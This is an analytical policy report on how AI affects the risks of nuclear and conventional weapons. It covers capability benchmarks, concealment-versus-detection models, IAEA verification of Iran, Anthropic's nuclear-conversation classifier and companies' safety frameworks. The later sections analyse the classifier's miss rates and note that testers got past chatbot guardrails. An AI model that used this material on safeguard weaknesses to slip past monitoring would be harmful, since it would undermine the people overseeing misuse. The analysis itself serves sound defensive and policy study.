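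Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience was never a reliable barrier, because the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues assigned their participants specific tasks, but an attacker can choose the easiest one that serves the purpose, as with the crude nuclear devices that Taylor warned about.

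It is also unclear how well results from biology apply to explosives. The participants could try as often as they liked in a safe laboratory with the supplies on hand. Mistakes have far worse consequences for a bomb-maker, so accurate advice may help him more. For nuclear weapons, such advice matters little until someone has the material. Better coaching would therefore matter most to beginners working with conventional explosives, because errors and inexperience have so far held them back.

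### Calculation, simulation and design

Most of the survey's nuclear experts agreed that AI could help with simulation and design if it had good data. They also stressed that a design that works on a computer may fail when built. Bajema and Zarka thought AI's role could expand dramatically if general models mastered the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology.

In physics, part of that condition has arguably been met. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, none about weapons, from specialists in many branches of theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while physicists from neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. Without hints, GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, for an average of less than $3 per problem. Without internet access, it and Anthropic's Claude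 Opus 5.5 each got 92%, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

The 2025 warning about unreliable answers therefore needs revising. Bajema and Zarka expected small groups to struggle because public models make plausible mistakes that only an expert would notice, but the best public models now make few mistakes on well-defined calculations. A group using an open-weight model might have more trouble. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the open-weight model that Chandra and colleagues singled out, scored only about half, though others may do better.

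The problems in the test were new applications of known methods, each with a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach such a calculation only after deciding what to ask and turning the question into mathematics. They knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an AI agent working alone, although agents had solved famous open problems in mathematics, sometimes for people with no formal mathematical training. Unlike a mathematician with a correct proof, someone with a correct weapons calculation would still have to build the entire weapon.

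Design was also never the main obstacle for a competent country, as the Nth Country Experiment suggested. Like the physicists in that experiment, an AI model has no test results to check a design against unless someone gives it secret data. Easier calculation is most useful to people who have many calculations to do and know which ones matter. It would therefore probably help a new state programme much more than a terrorist group, mostly by saving time.

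AI's ability to do research-level physics adds less for conventional bombs. Bomb-makers have long managed with published recipes and practice, so most of them don't need physics at that level.

### Long tasks without supervision

When Bajema and Zarka wrote, AI agents that carry out a long series of steps by themselves were still largely a prospect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes rapid progress since then. In one measurement from earlier in 2026, the best model tested had a 50% chance of finishing tasks that take a person about five hours, and this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would reach about 20 hours, or more than two working days, in about eight months.

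In principle, such agents could affect every stage that can be done on a computer, because they could take over the work of a research team. How much they would help depends on who supervises them. Suppose a project consists of 20 tasks, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. An unsupervised agent with one try at each task would complete the whole project about once in a million attempts, the same odds as a group facing Mueller's 20 barriers. But with a supervisor who can recognise a failed task and order another try, the project would take only about 40 tries in total, on average.

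The calculation helps explain why experienced people gain more. A beginner who doesn't notice that the first task failed will build the next 19 on that mistake. Inexperience matters less where a computer can check the result, as it can for much software and some mathematics. Where only a physical test would reveal the mistake, each new try takes time and materials and may attract attention.

Agents are also weaker when the work calls for judgement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent six days on open research problems. It completed a lot of engineering, but experts rejected both of the papers it wrote. More recent models may do better. So far, though, the best results come from tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, which favours organisations that can divide a large project into such tasks.

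### Links to machines that make things

The survey's experts were particularly concerned about AI combined with robots and 3D printers, because a beginner's lack of skill matters less if a machine can do the practical work. Most of the experts expected this to help only modestly with nuclear weapons, mainly with parts that contain no nuclear material, and they were sceptical that it would help with the most specialised components.

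Robots remain well behind the models that direct them. *ROSWORLD* (2026) compares five models on 40 ordinary computer tasks, performed on screen and then through a robot body. On screen, each model completed between 31 and 39 tasks. With robotic hands, GPT-6 Astra completed 28, another OpenAI model 16, Claude Opus 5.5 three, and the remaining two none. Overall, the models repeated only about a quarter of their on-screen successes through the robot. The best model did much better than that average, however, and future risk depends on the progress of the best models.

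Laboratory work is harder for AI than computer work. *LabVLA* (2026) presents an AI-guided laboratory robot that its developers tested mostly in simulation, and on four simple tasks with a real machine. They caution that a robot people could trust with a real experiment is still a long way off. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which only 1% saw AI delivering value in hands-on laboratory work, while 54% saw it in regulatory paperwork.

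Customers may not need to own robots to use them. In March 2026, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks opened an automated laboratory that lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language and immediately get a price. Such services could spare a novice much of the practical work, but their operators could also review orders and refuse them. As in the 1946 plan, a small number of large sites would be easier to watch than machines in private hands.

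For now, automation mainly helps those who already have factories, skilled operators and materials. That favours states, which might also need fewer people and smaller buildings. If capable robots became cheap, they would probably affect home-made bombs long before nuclear weapons, because the materials for home-made bombs are much easier to get.

### Research that opens new routes

The discussion so far assumes that fissile material is made by current methods. Several experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues were seriously concerned that AI and advanced manufacturing could make weapons-usable material easier to get, especially through secret uranium enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in a weapon. AI might explain specialised knowledge that is hard to find, or speed up research by identifying dead ends. It might also help discover methods that are smaller or harder to detect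 than today's.

This would do far more than improving a group's knowledge. If a new route made the material ten times easier to obtain for the group in the earlier example, which had a 20% chance of doing the rest, its overall chance would be

0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

This is twice what perfect knowledge could achieve, without any improvement in the group's skill.

There is no public evidence that AI has found such a route. Bajema and Zarka's respondents thought AI might help improve enrichment or solve problems with it, but expected the complexity of the work and the shortage of data to limit the benefit. AI's success in mathematics is only a rough guide to what it could do here, because a new industrial process has to work in actual equipment, which takes time and money to test. The experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed also emphasised how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear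 weapons programme.

Enrichment technology has nevertheless improved without AI, as the 1946 consultants acknowledged it might, and plants now need less money and energy. Further improvement would almost certainly help states first, because even a better process would need a plant, uranium and trained people. Small groups would benefit directly only if the process became cheap and simple enough for them to run, which would bring the world closer to Bostrom's thought experiment. They might benefit indirectly much sooner, because each additional country that makes the material is another place someone could steal it from.

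Shaw and colleagues add that easier enrichment could undermine nuclear forensics, presumably because investigators would struggle to trace a bomb's material to a plant they didn't know existed.

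## Hidden state programmes and the race between concealment and detection, 1991 to 2026

A secret enrichment plant helps a state only if it stays secret for long enough. Before 1991 inspectors had little chance of finding one, because the IAEA checked the plants that governments had declared but did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol*, Iraq did some of its secret weapons work in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting, and this work came to light only after the Gulf War. The inspectors could have done better, but most of the fault lay in the rules they worked under.

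*Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes the five-year review that followed, which ended in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to accept. The protocol gives inspectors wider access and requires states to report on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. If a state applies it faithfully, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use, not just the declared material. The agency had reached that conclusion for 72 countries by the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

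The protocol's weakness is that it is voluntary. Dozens of states have not ratified it, some presumably for reasons unrelated to weapons, so a refusal proves little. Iran applied it from January 2016 but stopped in February 2021.

### The Khan network

A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole plans for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the European company Urenco. The supply network he built for Pakistan's weapons programme later also served Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya's secret programme became public in December 2003. *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009) reports that the IAEA had noticed weak signs of it but could not tell whether they mattered. The agency's inspection system dealt with one state at a time, while Khan's suppliers worked across many.

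In November 2004 the IAEA set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade. From 2006 it asked governments for details of exports they had refused and suspicious enquiries their companies had received. A state building a secret plant usually has to buy some equipment abroad, and a seller may remember an enquiry even if no sale follows. If a transaction looks suspicious, the IAEA can question the state or, if its agreement with that state allows, send inspectors. But governments share this information voluntarily, and by the end of 2007 the agency had approached only about 20 of them.

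The political scientist Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's network slowed its customers down, though most accounts treat it as a disaster for nonproliferation. Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and came without the tacit knowledge of the people who drew them up. By one estimate, Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge design, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler machines themselves. The network's customers also all used the same parts, which gave intelligence agencies something to look for. In 2003 American and British agencies tracked a shipment from the factory towards Libya and had it intercepted.

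Montgomery calls the overall result a nonproliferation success. That seems right for Libya, which never got a weapon, but it is harder to accept for Iran. The network may have delayed Iran's programme, but Iran still learned to enrich uranium.

### Iran's unverified uranium

When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% usual for weapons. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, estimated that Iran could build as many as ten bombs with this uranium if it chose to, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

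In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said that it cannot verify the location or condition of that uranium, and cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it. The location of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium is also unknown, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. A few days later Grossi told reporters that he could not say where the material was or what had happened to it (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*).

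The IAEA describes the problem as a loss of "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors don't have to remeasure everything on each visit as long as they come regularly and their seals and cameras stay in place. After a gap, they have to start over. Before the strikes, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day. Iran let them back into some undamaged sites in autumn 2025, but by November 2026 they had access only to the Bushehr power plant.

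Even a full return by inspectors might not establish where all the uranium is. If they measured less than before, they would have to work out whether bombs had scattered the missing uranium, rubble had buried it or someone had moved it. Finding most of it would not be enough, because the rest could still matter. The uranium takes up far less space than the plant that enriched it, so inspectors try to track it from the moment it leaves the enrichment machines.

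IAEA inspectors have never seen one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran told the agency about the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency still has not confirmed the plant's exact location.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran says it does not have to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack, and points out that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. Its deputy foreign minister suggested that the agency probably wanted to inspect the damaged sites to learn how well American weapons had worked.

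These arguments are convenient for a government with something to hide, but they aren't absurd. An inspector who confirms that a site is peaceful also learns what is inside it and where, which would help anyone planning to bomb it.

### Which technologies states can agree to control

In Vaynman and Volpe's theory of arms control, an agreement has to reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but not so much that inspectors learn other secrets. They argue that two features of a technology determine how hard it is to do both.

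One is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors need to get closer. The other is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. If its use is widespread, close inspection reveals much more than the agreement requires. The table gives the four combinations, with some examples.

| | Few uses elsewhere | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
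|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, conventional explosives: agreements must protect other secrets |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements need close inspection | Drones, cyber weapons: a "dead zone" |

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles but wanted to inspect Soviet launch sites, because the same rockets and facilities served the Soviet space programme. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s military missiles stood in underground silos and looked different from space rockets. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Military and civilian satellite technology, however, became harder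 to tell apart. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Nuclear technology is hard to control because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But the technology has few other uses, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why so many states accepted close inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but raised no wider military concern. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

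Iran shows a limit to this argument, because its officials object to what inspectors might reveal about the nuclear sites themselves. Even narrow information about those sites is dangerous to a country that expects them to be bombed.

The theory is harder to apply to home-made bombs. Vaynman and Volpe classify conventional explosives as easy to recognise, but they are writing about national armies' weapons. By their criteria, the precursors of home-made bombs seem to belong in the dead zone. European governments can still regulate these precursors because each polices its own shops, so no state has to reveal secrets to a rival.

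Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its code, and the same model may do many other jobs that its owner wants to keep private. They predict that these problems will defeat attempts to limit military AI, and suggest regulating how states use it instead. Other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which may be tolerable for some uses of AI but would be a serious weakness if the damage were a nuclear explosion.

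Their prediction is plausible but rests on limited evidence. They examined 24 technologies, which gave 29 cases because some changed category over time. Only five cases were in the dead zone, and one did produce a treaty, the ban on biological weapons, though it has serious verification problems. They did not examine AI because they left out technologies that only support other weapons. They also had to judge for themselves how recognisable and how widespread each technology was.

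### A model of the race

Vaynman and Volpe hold the quality of monitoring constant so that they can isolate the effect of a technology's features. Allison and Herzog instead ask what happens when the tools for hiding a programme and the tools for finding it both improve, but at different speeds. Their model gives each side a score. P(t) is a state's ability to build a weapon without detection after t years, and D(t) is the rest of the world's ability to detect it. The difference between them is what they call the Relative Advantage Index:

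index = P(t) − D(t)

The model begins in 2025 with P at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, with detection well ahead. An index above zero means concealment has overtaken detection.

Allison and Herzog expect the concealment score to follow an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off near a ceiling, because companies continuously improve AI and manufacturing technology for paying customers. They expect the detection score, D, to rise in jumps, because governments tend to improve detection after a crisis, as they did after Iraq and Khan. In the basic version of the model, D rises by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 points in year 7.

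The S-curve has a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here g sets the speed of growth. In the slowest scenario, "Limited AI", g is 0.23, which would double P every three years if the ceiling did not slow it down. P reaches about 34 in year 3 and 53 in year 6, while D stands at 55. To find when concealment catches up, set P equal to 55:

1 + 5e^(−0.23t) = 120 / 55 ≈ 2.18

e^(−0.23t) ≈ 0.236

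t ≈ 1.44 / 0.23 ≈ 6.27 years

The second upgrade arrives in year 7 and raises D to 59, but by then P is at 60. Detection never regains the lead.

The model then turns the index into a chance of detection:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

Detection is almost certain at the starting index of −30. The probability falls to about 89% at −5 and 21% at +5, but never below 10%, because there is always some chance that a secret will get out. The model assumes an average of one secret attempt worldwide every 20 years.

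Allison and Herzog run each of three AI scenarios twice, once with the basic detection upgrades and once with a "moonshot" of three much larger upgrades in years 1, 3 and 6. The moonshot raises D to 82 and makes detection respond more sharply to the index. The table shows their estimates of the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. They calculated the 6.3-year crossing time themselves, and the other crossing times come from putting their numbers into the formula.

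| Scenario | Concealment doubles in | Basic upgrades: crossing | Basic upgrades: chance | Moonshot: crossing | Moonshot: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 6.3 years | 16% | 10.3 years | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 years | 23% | 7.2 years | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 years | 33% | 1.4 years | 32% |

Better detection almost eliminates the risk when AI advances slowly, but hardly changes it when AI advances fast. In the fastest scenario, all the extra investment delays the crossing by only about four months.

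A further version allows for opportunism. If concealment gets far enough ahead, states that had held back may attempt a hidden programme, which fits the deterrence inequality. The rate of attempts can rise to as much as four times the original. In the fastest scenario, opportunism raises the ten-year risk from 33% to 76%, or to 59% with the moonshot. The risk rises from 23% to 30% in the middle scenario and does not change in the slowest.

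Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances very fast, governments would gain more from controlling the technology or reducing states' reasons to want a bomb than from buying better detectors.

### What the result depends on

The model looks complicated, but one number largely determines the result. Detection is nearly certain well before the crossing and falls to about 10% soon after it. The expected number of undetected attempts is therefore close to

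0.05 × 0.9 × (10 − crossing time in years)

For a crossing at 6.27 years this gives 0.17, or about a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt. The same shortcut closely matches the other five estimates in the table. The estimates therefore depend mainly on when, if ever, concealment overtakes detection.

The assumptions guarantee that concealment eventually overtakes detection, because concealment can rise to 120, while detection stops at 59, or at 82 with the moonshot. Allison and Herzog write that with the moonshot and slow AI growth, detection stays ahead for the decade and the scores never cross. By their own formula, the scores cross about four months after the decade ends. They tested concealment ceilings between 100 and 140, all above the highest level detection can reach.

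Lowering the ceiling to 80 delays the crossing in the slowest scenario from 6.3 to 9.3 years, and the ten-year risk falls from 16% to roughly 4%. With a ceiling below 50, concealment would never catch up with detection, however fast AI improved. Nobody knows the right ceiling, because the scores do not measure anything observable.

The growth rates have a similar problem, because an AI agent that can work twice as long does not make a state twice as good at hiding an enrichment plant. The fastest rate is based on the observation that some AI capabilities double every seven months. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* gives an even shorter doubling time of four months for task length.

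If the fastest scenario were right, concealment would have overtaken detection during 2026. There is no public sign that it has, but this is weak evidence against the scenario. Even if the scenario were right, the chance of an undetected attempt by now would be only a few per cent, and the public would not know about it.

The rate of attempts is also uncertain. Allison and Herzog use 0.05 a year, and support this figure by counting the secret programmes discovered since 1991. Without two that began earlier, the count gives about 0.06 a year, but it cannot include programmes that nobody found.

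One of their suggestions for reducing the risk seems to contain a mistake. They say that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But in their formula, the risk is proportional to the chance of escaping detection, which would fall from 90% to 85%, reducing the risk by only about 6%. To halve it, the minimum would have to rise to 55%.

More fundamentally, Montgomery doubts that new technology changes the balance much, because a state that gains access to a technology must still learn to use it and fit it into a large, complicated programme while other states try to stop it. Khan's customers had plans and parts and still struggled. Past breakthroughs did not lead to a rapid spread of nuclear weapons, partly because governments tightened the rules each time a new route came to light.

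Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is cheap, general-purpose and already in use everywhere, so many states will have people who know how to use it. They compare these people to the hobby drone racers who became the core of Ukraine's military drone force. Khan's customers also had no one to explain why the designers had made particular choices, and AI might be able to do that. His network may therefore be a less reassuring precedent than Montgomery suggests.

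Still, Montgomery is probably right that a programme's progress will lag well behind that of AI, particularly at the stages that require construction. His argument that governments adapt is less reassuring, because they can respond to a new method only once they discover it, and the model is about programmes that nobody discovers. Inspection agencies are also bureaucracies, and can be as slow as the programmes to adopt new technology.

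The most useful lesson of Allison and Herzog's model, which they do not present as a forecast, is that when detection improves can matter more than how much it improves, because an upgrade does little good once concealment is far ahead.

### What AI has done for detection

The moonshot's upgrades are also assumptions, and few published studies measure how much AI helps to find secret nuclear work. The best available results come from trade records. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a two-year pilot project by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a research group.

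The researchers began with companies known to have taken part in illicit nuclear trade. They identified those companies' suppliers, then searched for other customers with similar trading patterns. This worked better than checking shipments against lists of controlled goods, because customs categories are too broad to separate nuclear equipment from other goods.

From one set of more than four million records, machine learning produced 50 new leads, few enough for a person to investigate. The researchers also reported that automated data preparation could save hundreds of hours and help find twice as many potentially risky companies as earlier manual work. These methods identified at least ten companies or other organisations that the US government then added to an export control list during the project.

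That is a real success, but the detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many illicit traders the programs missed. A search that starts from known offenders is also best at finding others who trade like them. Arterburn and colleagues suggest that evading detection may one day be impossible, which goes far beyond their results. Montgomery cites another project in which a machine-learning search of news articles failed to spot proliferation risks that experts already knew about.

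The problem in seismic monitoring is false detections. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban records ground vibrations at stations around the world, and software groups the signals into possible events. In the data used in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026), experts later rejected more than 58% of the events the software had generated.

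This is a much better starting point than the border detectors had, because about four alarms in ten are real events. If a program removed 90% of the false events and only 1% of the real ones, 1,000 alarms would shrink to about 470, and nearly nine in ten of those would be real. But the program would also discard about four real events, and although most real events are earthquakes or ordinary blasts, analysts would need to be confident that none of the four was a nuclear test. Seismic monitoring also detects a weapon only when someone tests it, by which time the secret programme has largely succeeded.

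Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world every day, and AI can search the images for changes that a person might miss. Allison and Herzog describe early promise in combining AI with thermal images, but add that automatic detection remains difficult because states disguise their sites. A government can also use the same images to learn which of its own buildings are easiest to spot. For now, the software mostly flags places for people to examine.

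Satellites can reveal construction at Iran's nuclear sites but can't account for its uranium. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no sign of repairs at the bombed sites, according to RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Satellites have also recorded vehicles moving near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored highly enriched uranium, but the images can't show whether the uranium is still there.

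AI could probably save inspectors much routine work. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that they spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities in 2025, which averages about ten days per facility. The IAEA already uses AI to improve remote monitoring and inspections. Software that reviews surveillance video could give inspectors more time for the sites that worry them. But Allison and Herzog warn that promising tools may go unused for years while agencies test them and states object to what they might reveal.

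None of these tools can replace permission to enter a building. The IAEA already knows which Iranian sites it wants to visit, though it doesn't know the exact location of the plant at Isfahan. Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in small steps, without waiting for a wider political agreement, but Iran has so far refused.

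## 2024 to 2026: safeguards on AI models, and the law

When people ask a company's chatbot for help with a weapon, their questions go to the company's computers. The company can therefore see requests that nuclear inspectors usually can't, and it can refuse to answer, alert its staff or close the account. But it first has to tell a physics student from someone who wants a bomb. This is unusually hard for nuclear weapons, because some of the knowledge needed to tell them apart is secret.

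In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the Energy Department's laboratories, to deal with part of this problem. NNSA staff had spent a year probing Claude for weaknesses in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They prepared the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into the classifier.

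The agency could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial data. Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Some were concerning and some were harmless. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the agency checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then corrected the classifier and repeated the process.

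The list presumably leaves out any sign too sensitive to share, so the classifier may miss questions that only someone with a security clearance would find alarming.

### What 96% accuracy means

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Because all its mistakes were concerning prompts that it missed, these figures reveal the make-up of the test. If c is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

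0.052 × c = 0.038

c ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the 300 prompts were concerning. That would be about 220 prompts, of which the classifier missed around 11. Only about 80 prompts would be harmless.

Real conversations surely have the opposite balance, with far more students than bomb-makers, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how the classifier will do in practice. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were concerning, a program that labelled everything harmless would be 99.9% accurate but miss every concerning one. The two kinds of error are also easy to mix up. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction because it first described the 5.2% error rate as the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged, when it was the share of harmful ones missed.

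The absence of false alarms is less reassuring than it sounds because there were so few harmless prompts. If the classifier's true false-positive rate is f, the chance that it makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts is (1 − f)^80. That chance is still 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%

The test therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a false-positive rate of up to about 3.7%. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without an error.

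This uncertainty matters because of the same base-rate problem that affects border detectors. If there were a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics and 100 concerning ones, the classifier would catch about 95 of the concerning ones. With a false-positive rate of 3.7%, it would also flag 37,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in 390 would be real. At 0.1%, there would be 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 12 would be real. Staff could investigate this second set much more easily. Eighty prompts are far too few to support Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions.

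The missed prompts may be less of a problem, because a weapons project involves many questions. If the misses were independent, someone who asked three concerning questions would go undetected all three times in only about 1 in 7,000 attempts. But the misses are probably related, since a person whose way of asking gets through once is likely to get through again. Anthropic also acknowledges that its artificial prompts were clear examples, and people with something to hide have a reason to be less clear.

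### On real conversations

Anthropic introduced the classifier as an experiment on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It soon raised false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Another program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these conversations as harmless. Border checks benefit in the same way from a second test whose errors have different causes.

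The classifier also passed an unplanned test when it flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than a test its makers designed, but professional testers' prompts may be easier to recognise than a cautious person's. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic, but did not publish how many conversations it flagged or how many of those were false alarms.

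Checking only a sample of conversations has an obvious cost, though a smaller one for long projects. If the company checked 10% of conversations (an invented figure) and the classifier caught 95% of the concerning ones among them, each concerning conversation would have a 9.5% chance of being flagged. Over 20 such conversations, the chance of at least one flag would be

1 − (1 − 0.095)^20 ≈ 86%

Sampling therefore suits nuclear weapons, which take years of work, better than it would suit home-made bombs, where a single conversation might be enough.

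### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, told Wired in October 2025 that the agency's tests proved little if Claude had never been trained on sensitive nuclear material. A model's answers may contain no secrets because its training data had none, so their absence does not show that the testers asked the right questions. She thought a classifier based on such an inconclusive result and common nuclear knowledge would be quite insufficient. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, prepares for future risks.

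Khlaaf is right that a weak model's failure to help is little evidence about a stronger one. But the classifier can be useful even if Claude knows no secrets, because a question can reveal what someone intends whether or not the model can answer it. Her argument is also weaker now that the best models can do research-level physics calculations. The Nth Country physicists produced a design without access to secrets, and a model might work out some of the same things. However, Anthropic's reply does not address how thorough the tests were, and outsiders cannot find out.

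Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra raise a related worry in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which is about using AI to speed up nuclear power plant licensing. Microsoft has said that such AI needs "real-time and project specific data". A model trained on that data might later reproduce some of it for the wrong person, and Khlaaf and Guerra doubt that AI companies have the expertise to tell which parts are sensitive. Their concern seems well founded, and regulators can still refuse to hand over the data.

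They go further and argue that attackers can always find a way past a model's guardrails. They also call the knowledge behind power plants and weapons "analogous", which is fair for enrichment but much less so for weapons design. GAO's covert tests support the claim about guardrails up to a point, since the investigators got past the safeguards on all four chatbots. But getting past a safeguard once is easier than doing it for months without anyone noticing.

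### Three companies' frameworks

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which define how capable a model must become before it needs stronger protections. Most of these frameworks group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. This grouping can hide how little a framework covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI used to test for nuclear risks more directly. Before releasing its o1 model in 2024, it had nine experts on radiological and nuclear topics question a version that had not been trained to refuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, concentrates on three "tracked" areas, one of which covers biological and chemical weapons. The revision made nuclear and radiological risks a "research category", which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains as an area that could cause severe harm but does not yet meet the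 criteria for tracking.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The framework has three tiers for CBRN risks, but the second concerns known biological or chemical threats, and the examples in the third are all biological. OpenAI says it has no nuclear tier because much of the necessary expertise is classified, there are large physical barriers such as access to fissile material, and nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

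The point about fissile material is sound and matches what the National Academies found. Secrecy is a good reason for OpenAI to rely on the government to test its models for nuclear risks, but a weaker reason not to define a threshold, because the government could tell the company whether a model had crossed it without explaining how it knew.

Anthropic's 2024 policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states (Anthropic, 2026). But the weapons thresholds in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) name only chemical and biological weapons. The policy also has a threshold for AI that can automate research in fields such as weapons development, though for now the company tests only whether AI can automate research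 on AI itself.

Dropping the state threshold seems hard to justify if Bajema and Zarka are right that states have the most to gain from AI in nuclear weapons work. Anthropic may have judged that the physical barriers are high enough, or that a state would use its own models. The company still works with the NNSA on nuclear risks, despite the narrower thresholds.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the broadest formal coverage. Its main CBRN threshold applies when a model could give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A new, lower level covers help with attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm, which might include a dirty bomb. In practice, Google uses scenarios to decide what counts. For Gemini 3 Pro, it looked for plausible situations in which the model could give an attacker meaningful help. Because the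 threshold combines all CBRN weapons, it is unclear how much of that work concerned nuclear weapons. Google also did not write the threshold with well-resourced states in mind.

| Company | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Conventional explosives | Baseline for measuring uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In the CBRN category, without a tier of their own | No category | Tools available in 2021 |
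| Anthropic | In earlier thresholds, not in current ones | No threshold | For novel chemical and biological weapons, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google | Part of a combined threshold | No threshold | No generative AI |

None of the three has a threshold for conventional explosives. OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. The Oklahoma City bomb killed 168 people, so a similar attack planned with a chatbot could cause enough deaths to qualify. But conventional bombs do not fit any of the framework's four categories, which are cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

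The companies also have ordinary rules against helping with bombs. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, has named high-yield explosives among its banned weapons since August 2025. But breaking a usage policy usually leads only to a refusal or a closed account, whereas reaching a threshold in a framework can stop a company from releasing a model until it has stronger protections. The frameworks focus on the weapons that could kill the most people, while the public cases of attackers using AI have mostly involved bombs, guns and knives.

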